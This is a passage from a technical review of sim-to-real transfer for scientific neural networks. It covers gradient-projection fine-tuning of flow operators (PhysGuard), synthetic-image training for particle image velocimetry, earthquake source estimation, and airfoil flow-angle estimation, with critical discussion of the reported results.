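Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network fits fine-grained noise in the measurements and neglects the large structures. This could happen because the same weights produce both the fine detail and the large-scale flow. Changing the weights to reproduce the noise in the training data lowers the training error, but it may also shift the predicted large-scale flow. A new flow has different noise, so fitting the old noise doesn't lower the error there, but the shift remains.

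Validation error during training gives this explanation some support. Zhou and colleagues measured it every 80 updates. On the cylinder, ordinary fine-tuning of FNO reached its lowest validation error after 160 of 4,000 updates, and CNO reached its lowest after 1,120. By the last update, CNO's test RMSE had risen from 0.04988 to 0.06144. On the other two systems, the lowest error came after at least 84% of the updates, and training to the end barely changed the result. Large-scale damage appeared on the system where the networks overfitted most, which also had the fewest training samples (about 5,000, compared with 9,500 for the controlled cylinder and 59,000 for the flame).

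But the timing is also evidence against noise as the main cause. With four samples per update, FNO reached its lowest validation error after training on only 640 samples, and CNO reached its lowest before completing one pass through the data. A network can hardly have memorised the noise in samples it has not trained on. The cylinder data should also be less noisy than most, because Hu and colleagues smoothed them over ten time steps. The networks may instead have fitted peculiarities of a few flows, or the update steps may have been too large.

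Some of the damage may also come from the misaligned cylinder trajectory that Xu and colleagues left out, if it is misaligned in the published data too. Repeating the CNO experiment without that trajectory would be an easy check.

The frozen wake that Mian and colleagues found came instead from how the data were scaled, so protecting the weights might not have prevented it. Their network, Walrus, normally divides each input sequence by the typical size of that sequence's values. With this scaling, the fine-tuned network learned to predict almost no change from one frame to the next. When they used a single scale for the whole dataset, the predicted vortices kept moving. The team suspects that each sequence's scale decayed as the network ran on its own outputs.

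### Choosing a checkpoint by RMSE

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Zhou and colleagues had 50 for each run and chose the one with the lowest validation RMSE. This is a standard defence against overfitting, and it avoided CNO's later rise to 0.06144. But it compares only total error. In the invented example, it would choose a checkpoint with errors of 26, 12 and 10 in the three bands (48 in total) over one with 18, 20 and 17 (55 in total), even though only the second improves the large-scale flow.

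One network can have a lower RMSE than another but a higher low-frequency error. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DeepONet twice on the cylinder, once from their own pretrained weights and once from weights that Hu and colleagues had published. Starting from the published weights gave a 29% lower RMSE (0.06613 against 0.09309) but a 5% higher low-frequency error (0.02661 against 0.02527).

A simple remedy would be to reject any checkpoint whose low-frequency validation error is higher than before fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues state almost this condition in their goal, which is to minimise error on real data while keeping low-frequency error at or below its pretrained level. However, they pursue it indirectly, through the weights, and do not test the simple rule. They also report only RMSE for the checkpoints they compare, so it is unclear whether the CNO run ever produced a checkpoint that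 was better on both RMSE and low-frequency error.

### How PhysGuard restricts the updates

For each layer separately, PhysGuard finds the weight changes that would most disturb the network's performance on simulated data and removes them from every fine-tuning update.

The method starts with N simulated samples, usually 200. It holds the pretrained weights fixed and computes a gradient for each sample, which gives the rate at which that sample's error changes with each weight in the layer. These gradients are the rows of an N × d matrix G, where d is the number of weights in the layer.

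The average of the gradients would be of little use, because in a trained network they nearly cancel. PhysGuard uses their squares and products instead, collected in the empirical Fisher information matrix:

F = GᵀG / N

For a small weight change δ, the quantity δᵀFδ is, to first order, the average squared change in the samples' errors. A small step therefore changes the simulated errors most along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues.

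If a layer has two weights and its gradients on two samples are (2, 0.2) and (−2, 0.2), F has 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first weight accounts for 99% of the sensitivity. The average gradient, (0, 0.2), doesn't show this because the first weight's two gradients cancel.

In a real layer, F is far too large to compute, since it has d² entries and d can be in the millions. GGᵀ has only N² entries, or 40,000 for 200 samples, and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as GᵀG. If GGᵀv = λv, then multiplying both sides by Gᵀ gives GᵀG(Gᵀv) = λ(Gᵀv). So each eigenvector v of the small matrix gives an eigenvector Gᵀv of the large one.

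PhysGuard ranks these directions by eigenvalue and protects the fewest whose eigenvalues together make up 90% of the total. The protected directions, scaled to length one, form the columns of a matrix U. In the twelve pairs, PhysGuard protected between 1% and 12% of the N candidate directions, with a median of 4%.

Fine-tuning on measured data then proceeds as usual, except that PhysGuard changes each gradient g before the update:

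g_proj = g − αUUᵀg

The product Uᵀg gives the gradient's component along each protected direction, and multiplying by U turns these components back into a change of weights. The main experiments use α = 1, which removes the protected part completely. Setting α = 0 subtracts nothing and is the same as ordinary fine-tuning. In the two-weight example, U is (1, 0), so with α = 1 a gradient of (0.5, 0.8) from real data becomes (0, 0.8).

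Finding U took 2 to 33 minutes per network and system, and it has to happen only once. The protection is approximate because the optimiser rescales the gradients after the projection. On the cylinder, the protected directions still accounted for up to 1.5% of the squared weight change, compared with 6 to 11% under ordinary fine-tuning.

### The link to large-scale flow

This calculation has no explicit term for vortices or low frequencies. To test whether the protected directions control large-scale flow, Zhou and colleagues changed the weights of one FNO layer by a small step along a chosen direction. They ran the original and altered networks on 40 measured samples and subtracted one output from the other. They then used a Fourier transform to calculate the share of the difference's energy in the lowest third of spatial frequencies.

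This share was between 0.997 and 1.000 for the 50 leading Fisher directions, and between 0.58 and 0.81 for ten random directions. The other three networks gave similar results, with at least 0.996 for the leading directions. The most sensitive directions therefore change the output almost only at large scales.

The probe does not show that these directions contain correct physics. A direction that added the same velocity everywhere would score 1, although it has nothing to do with vortices. The probe also measures how much the output changes, not whether the original output was right.

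### Penalties instead of a projection

Two older methods keep fine-tuned weights close to their pretrained values θ* by adding a penalty to the error on real data. L2-SP, where SP stands for starting point, penalises all changes equally:

error on real data + (λ/2) Σ_j (θ_j − θ*_j)²

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each weight's term by its importance, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher matrix:

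error on real data + (λ/2) Σ_j F_jj (θ_j − θ*_j)²

In both, λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights can still move far if the gradient from the real data is large enough, whereas a full projection removes the protected part of the gradient regardless of its size.

EWC also penalises changes to each weight separately, even when the error depends on a combination of weights. Suppose only the sum of two weights affects the simulated error, and the sample gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the simulated error unchanged, but EWC penalises this as heavily as raising both by 1. PhysGuard would protect only the direction in which both weights rise or fall together. Earlier gradient-projection methods used the same principle, but mostly to preserve a network's performance on a sequence of earlier tasks.

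| Low-frequency error on the cylinder | FNO | CNO | DeepONet | Transolver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.01829 | 0.01379 | 0.02793 | 0.03362 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.01651 | 0.01585 | 0.02527 | 0.03349 |
| L2-SP | 0.01739 | 0.01506 | 0.02627 | 0.03370 |
| EWC | 0.01596 | 0.01355 | 0.02599 | 0.03361 |
| PhysGuard | 0.01131 | 0.01148 | 0.01957 | 0.03097 |

EWC brought CNO's low-frequency error just below its original level, but L2-SP did not. On DeepONet and Transolver, both penalties left slightly more low-frequency error than ordinary fine-tuning. L2-SP could also restrict a network too much. On the controlled cylinder, FNO's RMSE was 0.01191 with L2-SP and 0.00997 without it. Zhou and colleagues did not tune each method separately, so a better choice of λ might narrow the gap to PhysGuard.

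### How much the protection gained

On the cylinder, PhysGuard gave a low-frequency error 22 to 32% lower than ordinary fine-tuning did for FNO, CNO and DeepONet, and about 8% lower for Transolver. RMSE was also lower for all four networks. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, and every gain on the cylinder was larger than the variation between seeds. For CNO, the low-frequency error was 0.0115 ± 0.0003 with PhysGuard and 0.0159 ± 0.0002 without it.

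PhysGuard helped much less on the other two systems. FNO's RMSE on the flame was 0.0254 ± 0.0005 with PhysGuard and 0.0256 ± 0.0006 without it, and several other differences were also within one standard deviation. On the controlled cylinder, FNO did very slightly worse with PhysGuard. The strong evidence for PhysGuard therefore comes only from the system with doubtful data.

PhysGuard also reduced forgetting. On the cylinder, ordinary fine-tuning raised the networks' errors on simulated test flows by 13 to 29%, compared with 5 to 13% for PhysGuard.

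As a control, Zhou and colleagues protected the same number of random directions, and the results were close to ordinary fine-tuning. This was almost certain to happen, because a few random directions among thousands or millions contain hardly any of the gradient, so removing them changes little. A more demanding control would use smaller update steps, which also limit movement in the sensitive directions.

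In another experiment, they took the ordinarily fine-tuned networks and removed the part of the weight change that lay in the protected directions. CNO's forgetting fell only from 12.8 to 12.4%, and its RMSE rose slightly, from 0.04988 to 0.05021. This complicates the explanation, because the networks should have recovered if that part of the change had caused the damage. PhysGuard's benefit therefore seems to depend on restricting the updates during training, which also alters how the other weights change.

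Additional fine-tuning without protection may reduce error as much as protection does. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same four kinds of network on the cylinder without protection and reached a lower RMSE than PhysGuard with all four. For CNO, their RMSE was 0.0403, compared with 0.04635 for PhysGuard. They started from different pretrained weights and used five to ten times as many training samples, counting repeats. A test with DeepONet suggests that protection can still help when the pretrained weights are better. With the published weights and the smaller number of training samples, PhysGuard lowered RMSE from 0.06613 to 0.05360 and low-frequency error by 15%.

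### Where protection blocked useful learning

PhysGuard failed on DPOT-S, the small version of DPOT. On the flame, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the RMSE from 0.03957 to 0.02668, but fine-tuning with PhysGuard lowered it only to 0.03712, losing about four-fifths of the improvement. The large-scale flow was also less accurate with PhysGuard, with a low-frequency error of 0.00767 compared with 0.00388 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the controlled cylinder, the RMSE was 0.01350 with PhysGuard and 0.00996 without it. PhysGuard lowered DPOT-S's low-frequency error only on the cylinder, from 0.01026 to 0.00935, but it raised the RMSE there.

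Zhou and colleagues connect the failure to the Fisher matrix. PhysGuard relies on a few directions accounting for most of the sensitivity, which leaves the rest free for learning. In DPOT-S, the sensitivity was spread across more directions. After general pretraining, it took 5.5% of the candidate directions to reach the 90% threshold in a typical layer. After further training on the cylinder simulations, it took 13% in a typical layer and 21% in the layers inside the transformer blocks.

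This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The typical figure of 13% is barely above the 12% that PhysGuard protected in one of the successful pairs. Zhou and colleagues also measured the spread on the cylinder, where protection did the least harm, but not on the flame, where it did the most harm.

### When the simulator's large scales are wrong

PhysGuard assumes that what the network learned about large-scale flow from the simulator is worth keeping. There is some reason to doubt this for the cylinder flows, because the simulation is two-dimensional and the real wake is three-dimensional. Before fine-tuning, the four networks had relative low-frequency errors between 0.53 and 0.86 on the measured cylinder flows, so the average error in a large-scale component was more than half the size of the component itself.

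Even so, PhysGuard brought the relative low-frequency error below its original level in all twelve main pairs, so keeping the simulated large-scale flow intact can't alone explain the gains. Protecting a few directions evidently left the networks enough freedom to correct much of the simulator's error.

The same protection can block a correction, as the invented pressure sensor shows. Suppose the real sensor's only error is that it always reads 0.05 too high. The right formula is then angle = 10c − 0.5, but the simulation-trained network uses angle = 10c, so it overestimates every angle by 0.5 degrees. The network has two weights, a slope and an offset. If the simulated readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2 and the simulated answers carry a little random noise, a single direction in the space of these weights accounts for 94% of the Fisher total. Moving along that direction raises both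 the slope and the offset, and so raises every estimate.

To correct the bias, the weights must move mainly the opposite way along this direction, but PhysGuard removes movement along it from every update. If the real readings cover about the same range, the best formula that fine-tuning can still reach is roughly angle = 10.23c − 0.15. Its errors range from 0.35 to 0.62 degrees, and its RMSE is 0.49 degrees instead of 0.50. More measurements would not help, because the updates still could not move the weights in the direction needed.

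An engineer can detect this by fine-tuning the network with and without protection and comparing low-frequency errors on held-out measurements. If the unprotected network has clearly lower errors, as DPOT-S did on the flame, the protection is preserving something wrong or blocking a necessary change.

Cho and Park avoid the assumption by using measured data to decide which parts of a prediction to change. They fine-tune the network in the ordinary way, freeze it, and train a second network to correct its output in repeated steps. On the cylinder, the best number of steps fell as frequency rose, so no single number suited the whole field. Their method therefore divides the prediction by frequency, orientation and measured quantity. For each part, it fits a mixture of the original and corrected predictions on measurements that the second network did not train on. They report lower errors than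 with ordinary fine-tuning on all five RealPDEBench systems. In the main version, however, the original prediction comes from the fine-tuned network, so it already contains any damage that fine-tuning did to the large-scale flow, and the corrections have to repair that damage.

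## Particle images and seismic signals: training on randomised simulations

Fine-tuning on real measurements requires knowing the right answer for each one. Nobody knows the exact answer for a photograph of particles in a flow, or for a seismometer's record of an earthquake deep underground. Researchers who build networks for these data therefore rely heavily on domain randomisation, varying things like the lighting, the Earth's layers or the set of working sensors in their simulations.

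Conventional PIV software uses cross-correlation to measure displacement. It shifts each small window of the first photograph across the second and takes the shift that matches best. Each window yields one average displacement, so the result is coarser than the photograph and blurs sharp changes in velocity. A neural network can return a displacement for every pixel, but it has to learn this from images with a known displacement at every pixel. Zhang and Piggott (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Particle Image Velocimetry*, point out that such data are hard to obtain for real flows and that people can't label particle images accurately by hand. Cross-correlation results could serve as labels, but the network would then learn to reproduce their blurring.

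### How to make a pair of particle images

Terpin, Bonomi and colleagues (2025), in *SynthPix*, describe a generator of synthetic images that works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a displacement field, with a horizontal shift u and a vertical shift v at every point. It can come from a flow simulation or a formula.
2. Scatter particles at random positions.
3. Draw each particle as a blurred spot whose brightness follows a Gaussian curve, and add up the spots.
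4. Move each particle from (x, y) to (x + u, y + v) and draw the second image.
5. Hide some particles in only one of the images, as if they had entered or left the sheet of laser light, and add noise and uneven lighting.

The right answer is the displacement field from the first step, and it stays exact however poor the images look.

Suppose a spot is centred at x = 40.3 and has a width (σ) of one pixel. The pixels at 40 and 41 get 96% and 78% of the peak brightness. If the flow moves the particle 3.2 pixels to the right, the spot's centre moves to 43.5, and the pixels at 43 and 44 both get 88%. These differences in brightness let software measure displacements much smaller than a pixel.

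SynthPix hides particles with a fixed probability. *Shallow may be better* (Mucignat, Zdybał and Lunati, 2026), a paper on small PIV networks, calculates the loss partly from the flow. In an incompressible flow, ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂w/∂z = 0, where w is the velocity perpendicular to the light sheet. If the flow spreads out within the sheet, fluid must be entering through its faces. The paper's generator multiplies the absolute value of ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y by the time between images to get the share of particles lost at each point. It then adds a random share, usually small, and caps the total at 50%. The random share matters because a uniform flow straight through the sheet also removes particles, even though it doesn't spread out within the sheet.

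Like every generator, SynthPix simplifies some things. It assumes the camera faces the light sheet squarely, does not place particles at different depths within the sheet, and ignores interference between overlapping spots.

### The networks of 2020 and 2021

Zhang and Piggott built what they believe was the first PIV network trained without true velocities. During training, it estimates the displacement between two images, shifts the second image back by that amount, and adjusts its weights to reduce the remaining difference in brightness from the first. Two more terms in the training error penalise abrupt changes in the flow and disagreement between the forward estimate and the one made with the images swapped. Because it doesn't need true velocities, a network like this could train on real photographs, but Zhang and Piggott used a public collection of 15,050 synthetic pairs, half for training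 and half for testing.

RAFT-PIV followed in 2021 and was trained on image pairs with known velocities. It compares every point in the first image with every point in the second, then refines its estimate repeatedly. Lagemann, Klaas and Schröder (2021) also adapted the design to train without known velocities in *Unsupervised Recurrent All-Pairs Field Transforms for Particle Image-Velocimetry*.

Lagemann and Schröder, in *Deep Recurrent Neural Networks for Optical Flow Learning in Particle-Image Velocimetry*, consider tests on real experiments essential because synthetic images can't reproduce every physical effect. Near walls, the average velocities from RAFT-PIV closely matched direct numerical simulation, which resolves all the eddies, while cross-correlation underestimated how steeply the velocity changed. This comparison works only for averages, since no simulation reproduces the individual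 eddies in a given photograph.

### PIV-FlowDiffuser: from ordinary video to particle images

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIV-FlowDiffuser*, started with a diffusion model that had been pretrained on colour video from general computer vision, including the Sintel and KITTI collections, but never on particle images. The model starts from a random displacement field and removes the noise in steps, guided by the two images. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on synthetic particle images and used real photographs only for testing, so the fine-tuning adapts the network to PIV in general, not to a particular wind tunnel.

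They used two public synthetic sets: 14,150 image pairs with dense, bright particles, and 20,000 image pairs with fewer and dimmer particles, more noise and larger displacements. The table gives the average endpoint error, which is the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true displacements.

| Network | Trained on | Error on clean set | Error on noisy set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
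| RAFT-PIV | Clean set | 0.087 | 4.756 |
| RAFT-PIV | Noisy set | 0.211 | 0.354 |
| PIV-FlowDiffuser | Clean set | 0.035 | 0.554 |
| PIV-FlowDiffuser | Noisy set | 0.102 | 0.312 |

RAFT-PIV's error grew 55-fold when the network was trained on clean images and tested on noisy ones. PIV-FlowDiffuser's grew 16-fold, still a large increase given that both datasets were simulated and the shift was in image quality and displacement. Training on the noisy set removed most of this increase for both networks, but their errors on clean images were then two to three times as high as after training on the clean set.

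PIV-FlowDiffuser was only slightly more accurate than RAFT-PIV when both were trained on the noisy set. Its error was 12% lower (0.312 versus 0.354), although Zhu and colleagues, who report these figures, write that it cut RAFT-PIV's error by half. RAFT-PIV was more accurate on four of the seven types of flow.

It is hard to tell how much the video pretraining contributed, because Zhu and colleagues report only that the network gave unsatisfactory results when trained from scratch, without giving its errors. FlowFormer-PIV, another network pretrained on video, also had a smaller error than RAFT-PIV when the images changed from clean to noisy (1.25 instead of 4.76), although its error on clean images was four times as large. This is some evidence that pretraining makes a network more robust, but all these networks also differ in design.

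The accuracy on clean images probably comes instead from enlarging the input. Zhu and colleagues double the size of each image before it enters the network. Without this step, but with the same pretraining and fine-tuning, the network's errors on the clean set were roughly four to six times as high, and it did worse than RAFT-PIV on four of five flows.

The comparison with cross-correlation also overstates the network's advantage. Zhu and colleagues took their figures for WIDIM, a standard cross-correlation method, from earlier papers. Mucignat and colleagues found that these figures are root mean squared errors, not the smaller average endpoint errors, and that a well-tuned WIDIM has lower errors than the published ones even on the same measure. Zhang and Piggott used the same WIDIM figures. On the clean set, PIV-FlowDiffuser's error is three to nine times lower than the published WIDIM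 errors, but only about two to three times lower than those from re-running WIDIM with the better window size for each flow.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the network on real photographs. On a laboratory rig with a known displacement field, the average error was 0.158 pixels, over four times the error on clean synthetic images. The estimated field had some square artefacts near the centre, where the true pattern is circular. They give no cross-correlation error for this rig, so the result doesn't show which method is more accurate on it.

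Their other real images come from air flowing over a wavy wall in a wind tunnel. A version of RAFT-PIV trained on the clean set failed on them. Particles moved by up to 12 pixels in these images but by less than 10 in the training images. This looks like a plain covariate shift. Versions trained on the noisy set, which has larger displacements, gave acceptable results with some outliers. PIV-FlowDiffuser gave results comparable to cross-correlation even when trained on the clean set.

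### Smaller networks and particles that disappear

Mucignat and colleagues' network, LIMA³, has 589,000 weights, about a ninth as many as the general-purpose RAFT network. They based its size on the physics of the measurement. Experimenters usually set the time between photographs so that particles move 10 to 20 pixels, and a network gains little from searching much further than that.

The width of the image region that can affect one output is

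L = R + (2s + D − 1) × S

Here R is the width of the patch that one feature covers, s is the search range in feature steps, D is the width of the area the final layers combine, and S is the number of pixels per step. The earlier network had six levels, which gives 379 + 70 × 64 = 4,859 pixels. The new one has three levels and a smaller D, which gives 59 + 18 × 8 = 203 pixels. In matched tests, reducing the number of levels lowered the average error by only 0.005 pixels, so the main benefits are higher speed and lower memory use. The fastest version processes 900 pairs of 640 × 480 images per second.

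They trained LIMA³ from scratch on an endless supply of new image pairs. The flows are random fields, with no fluid simulation behind them. Each pair has its own random settings:

| Setting | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Displacement | 0 to 20 pixels |
| Size of flow structures | 3 to 155 pixels |
| Particles per pixel | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Particles lost between images | 0 to 50% |
| Brightness, separately for each image | 0.5 to 1.5 times normal |
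| Reflections, stripes or opaque objects | In a quarter of the samples |

The next table compares errors on the clean benchmark set. The fourth column shows LIMA³ with this broad training, and the last column shows the same network retrained on the benchmark's own training images. WIDIM appears with two window sizes.

| Flow | WIDIM, 16-pixel windows | WIDIM, 8-pixel windows | LIMA³, broad training | LIMA³, benchmark training |
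| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backward-facing step | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Turbulent channel | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.026 |
| DNS turbulence | 0.193 | 0.109 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Cylinder | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Sea surface | 0.194 | 0.096 | 0.081 | 0.041 |

The broadly trained network was clearly better than cross-correlation on the two most turbulent flows and about as good on the cylinder. On the two smoothest flows, cross-correlation with large windows did better, because averaging over more particles reduces noise and there is little detail to blur. A high-resolution version of RAFT-PIV, trained on the benchmark, had the lowest error on all five flows (0.005 to 0.025).

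On 100 image pairs that none of the networks had trained on, the same RAFT-PIV version still had the lowest error, at 0.056 pixels, compared with 0.066 for LIMA³ and 0.069 for WIDIM with small windows. But the errors varied by about 0.04 pixels from pair to pair, so the 0.003-pixel gap between LIMA³ and WIDIM is weak evidence that LIMA³ is more accurate.

Mucignat and colleagues tested the effect of lost particles on generated images of a flow with a wavy horizontal displacement of up to 1 pixel and no vertical displacement, so any vertical displacement in the output is noise. With half the particles lost, LIMA³ had a noise of 0.16 pixels. The same design trained on the noisy public set had 1.95 pixels, which is more than the largest displacement in the flow. They found no sign of lost particles in either of the two public sets, although particle loss is a major source of error in real PIV.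 The two versions of LIMA³ were also trained on different flows, so the comparison shows how much the training images matter but does not isolate the effect of particle loss.

The outputs also don't always look noisier when they get worse. As particle loss rose from 0 to 40%, random fluctuations in the output of high-resolution RAFT-PIV lined up with the wave pattern and exaggerated its height. This made the resolution appear to improve, with the finest detail it seemed to resolve shrinking from 6.1 to 4.0 pixels. A lower-resolution version had the opposite problem, and its estimated flow shrank towards zero. Someone without the true flow field for comparison could easily mistake either output for a real flow, so both failures are silent.

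### Checking a network on real photographs

On real photographs, a network's output is usually compared with a cross-correlation result, which has errors of its own. The difference between the two equals the network's error minus the reference's error. Suppose cross-correlation blurs a narrow jet and returns 4.6 pixels where the true displacement is 5.0. A perfect network then appears to be wrong by 0.4 pixels, while a network that blurs the jet in the same way appears to have no error. A preprint by Zhu and colleagues called cross-correlation the "current gold standard" for the wavy-wall images. The journal version calls it only a "reference method", which is more accurate. The same doubt applies wherever PIV velocities are used as the right answers, as in RealPDEBench.

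Mucignat and colleagues check displacement estimates without a reference velocity. They use the estimated displacement to move the particles in the first image half-way forward and those in the second half-way back, then measure how far apart the matching particles end up. They applied this test to sixteen experimental set-ups, including a cable-car model, a row of buildings and a robotic fish. LIMA³ and WIDIM left similar offsets, while the lower-resolution RAFT-PIV left much larger ones. The comparison did not include the high-resolution RAFT-PIV, which had led on the synthetic tests. That version is hard to use in practice because an image of 256 × 256 pixels fills 32 GB of memory.

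This check catches large errors well, but it can match a particle to the wrong one. At a density of 0.1 particles per pixel, the nearest neighbour is on average only about 1.6 pixels away, so a wrong displacement may still put a particle on top of another. The check probably also favours cross-correlation a little, because cross-correlation selects the displacement that makes the images match. The check can't detect a camera calibration error, which would give a wrong velocity from a correct displacement.

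Terpin and colleagues tested their image generator differently. They estimated the flow in real photographs by cross-correlation, generated synthetic images with that flow, and estimated the flow again from those images. The two estimates differed by 0.54 pixels on average, with a median of 0.37. The team considers this adequate for practical use, but it is several times larger than the differences between good PIV methods. The test is also weak evidence of accuracy on the real images, because the first estimate is treated as the truth, so a program that always returned zero displacement would get a perfect score.

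Testing on a known motion, as on Zhu and colleagues' rig, gives the clearest answer, but a mechanically produced motion may lack the fine turbulence and particle loss that make real flows hard to measure.

### Earthquakes recorded by a changing set of stations

In *SourceNet*, Jia, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a network to work out how a fault moved during an earthquake. The network is called Sensoformer in later versions of the paper. It takes ground-motion records from whichever stations picked up the earthquake and returns six numbers, which give the orientation of the fault, the direction of slip and the magnitude.

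The network first processes each station separately, using six seconds around the arrival of each of the two main waves, together with the station's position, its distance from the earthquake and the strength of the signal. It then compares all the stations with each other. Their number and order can change between earthquakes. When Jia and colleagues replaced the comparison with simple averaging, the error on synthetic earthquakes rose from 10.2 to 28.4 degrees. This error is the Kagan angle, the smallest rotation that turns the estimated fault movement into the true one, and it can't exceed 120 degrees.

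They simulated 100,000 earthquakes and randomised four things:

- The Earth's structure comes from 17 models of southern California, in which the speed of the waves depends only on depth.
- The background noise comes from real recordings and includes effects such as ocean waves and traffic.
- The signals get random time shifts and changes of strength, and a fading tail that imitates waves scattered by irregular rock.
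- Some stations drop out at random.

The positions of the earthquakes and stations come from a real catalogue. Most earthquakes in the region are strike-slip, with the two sides of the fault sliding past each other horizontally. Jia and colleagues sampled all orientations of fault movement evenly, rather than taking them from the catalogue, so that the network would also learn the rare types.

They then fine-tuned the whole network on about 1,780 real earthquakes (70% of 2,544), with update steps a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. To limit how much the network forgot about the rare types, they included those types in training more often than they occur in the catalogue.

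On real earthquakes kept out of training, the fine-tuned network had a mean error of 26.2 degrees and a median of 19.4, compared with a mean of 10.2 degrees on synthetic earthquakes. Its average error in magnitude was 0.11 on the real earthquakes and 0.07 on the synthetic ones. A large sim-to-real gap remains after randomisation and fine-tuning.

Jia and colleagues do not report the network's error on real earthquakes before fine-tuning, or the error of the same network trained only on real earthquakes. So we can't tell how much fine-tuning improved the network, or whether the 100,000 simulations helped at all. Their evidence for randomisation is a two-dimensional plot of the internal features of two networks, one pretrained on clean simulations and the other on randomised ones, both fine-tuned on the same real data. Real and simulated earthquakes formed separate clusters in the first network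 and overlapped in the second. Jia and colleagues write that this "proves" randomisation is necessary, but overlapping features do not guarantee right answers, because under a concept shift a real and a simulated earthquake could have the same features and different fault movements.

The remaining error is hard to interpret because the real labels are estimates too. Analysts derived them from seismic records, and the uncertainty can reach 35 degrees for the less reliable part of the catalogue. Careful catalogues typically disagree by 20 to 30 degrees. Jia and colleagues conclude that their network has effectively reached the limit set by the labels, and even suggest that it is more consistent than the labels. The first claim is plausible, though 35 degrees is the upper end of the uncertainty and not a typical value. Testing the second would require a better reference, since a score measured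 against the labels can't show that the network is better than they are. The network may also learn the catalogue's systematic mistakes during fine-tuning, which would improve its score because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

### What randomisation leaves out and what it costs

Randomised training minimises an average error over all the simulated settings:

average over y and s of ‖f(x(y, s)) − y‖²

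Here y is the right answer, s stands for settings such as noise or lighting, x(y, s) is the simulated sensor data, and f is the network. For a given input, the best possible output is the average of all the right answers that could have produced it under the simulated settings. The network can adjust for the settings if the input reveals them; otherwise its output has to be a compromise between them. A particle image reveals them quite well, because its thousands of spots show how dense, bright and noisy the image is.

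This compromise may partly explain why, on the clean benchmark, LIMA³ had errors 1.6 to 2.2 times as high after broad training as after training on the benchmark's own images. Some of the difference surely comes from the flows themselves, since the random fields used in broad training do not resemble real wakes or channels. Wide ranges can still be a good choice, because a user rarely knows in advance how many particles will leave the light sheet.

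Widening the ranges does not help with an effect that none of them covers. The public PIV sets varied the noise and the flow, but apparently not the number of lost particles. Clouds of vapour bubbles are another such effect, and *Domain-Adapted Deep Optical Flow for Multiphase Velocimetry in Unsteady Cloud Cavitation* (2026) describes a network fine-tuned on synthetic images made for these two-phase flows. In the earthquake simulations, all 17 models of the Earth consist of flat layers, which cannot bend waves sideways as real rock can. The random time shifts and scattered tails imitate some of this effect. Jia and colleagues acknowledge their assumption that the simulations cover the physics of the real world. Their simulations do not include earthquakes that break several faults at once, and these remain difficult.

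The invented pressure sensor illustrates both problems. The simulator used c = 0.10 × angle, while the real tunnel follows c = 0.09 × angle + 0.05. Suppose the engineers suspect an offset and simulate offsets of 0 and 0.10 with equal probability. A single reading is not enough to identify the offset, so the network learns the average of the two answers, angle = 10c − 0.5. On simulated data it is now wrong by half a degree whenever both offsets are possible, whereas the original network made no error on its own simulations.

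In the real tunnel, the offset of 0.05 is exactly in the middle of the range the engineers simulated, but the slope of 0.09 is outside it.

| True angle | Error with the original simulation | Error with randomised offsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2° | +0.3° | −0.2° |
| 5° | 0.0° | −0.5° |
| 12° | −0.7° | −1.2° |
| RMSE over the three | 0.44° | 0.76° |

Randomising the offset removed the error from the offset. But that error had partly cancelled the error from the slope, so the network became less accurate overall.

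## Estimating flow speed and angle of attack from pressure and vibration sensors

Real versions of the invented pressure tap use dozens of sensors instead of one. A network estimates the flow speed and angle of attack from the pressures along a wing or the vibrations of a vehicle's skin. Engineers usually measure the speed with pressure probes and the angle with vanes, inertial sensors or optical instruments, so the network would be a second source for both.

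### The cost of a small error

In a wind tunnel, most other results depend on the speed and the angle. Engineers convert a measured lift force L into a lift coefficient:

C_L = 2L / (ρV²S)

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed and S the wing area. Because the speed is squared, a speed reading that is 1% too low makes the coefficient 2% too high. Drag is even more sensitive to errors in the angle. A force balance that turns with the model measures forces along and across it, and engineers need the angle to convert these into lift and drag. If a wing has 20 times as much lift as drag, an angle error of 0.1 degrees changes the calculated drag by 0.17% of the lift, which is 3.5% of the drag.

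A wing stalls above a certain angle of attack. A control system that reads the angle too low may let the aircraft stall, and one that reads it too high may push the nose down unnecessarily. *Predicting onflow parameters using transfer learning for domain and task adaptation* (Yılmaz and Bekemeyer, German Aerospace Center, 2025) describes the usual safeguard. Modern fly-by-wire aircraft carry several angle-of-attack sensors, generally up to three, and compare their readings before passing a value to the flight controls.

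This voting fails when two faulty sensors agree. Suppose the true angle is 12 degrees, two vanes have frozen at 4 degrees, and the third still works. The median of the three readings is 4 degrees, so the system rejects the only good sensor. A network that estimated 11.3 degrees from surface pressures would tie the vote. The system still couldn't determine which pair was right, but it could detect that there was a fault.

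The network is useful here only if it fails independently of the vanes. A network can also detect sensor faults directly. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022) describes such a detector, developed with simulated and real flight data from five aircraft.

### One airfoil and two turbulence models

Yılmaz and Bekemeyer studied a two-dimensional wing section, the NLR 7301, at speeds of 40 to 70 m/s and angles of attack of −15 to 17 degrees. All their data come from steady RANS simulations, including the target data, which stand in for wind tunnel measurements. They used the Spalart-Allmaras turbulence model, which adds one equation, for the source data and a more detailed Reynolds stress model for the target data.

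One network estimates the angle of attack and another estimates the flow speed. Each receives the pressure at 75 evenly spaced points around the airfoil. Roughly, the angle sets the shape of this pressure curve and the speed sets its scale. The scale triples between 40 and 70 m/s because pressure differences grow with the square of the speed.

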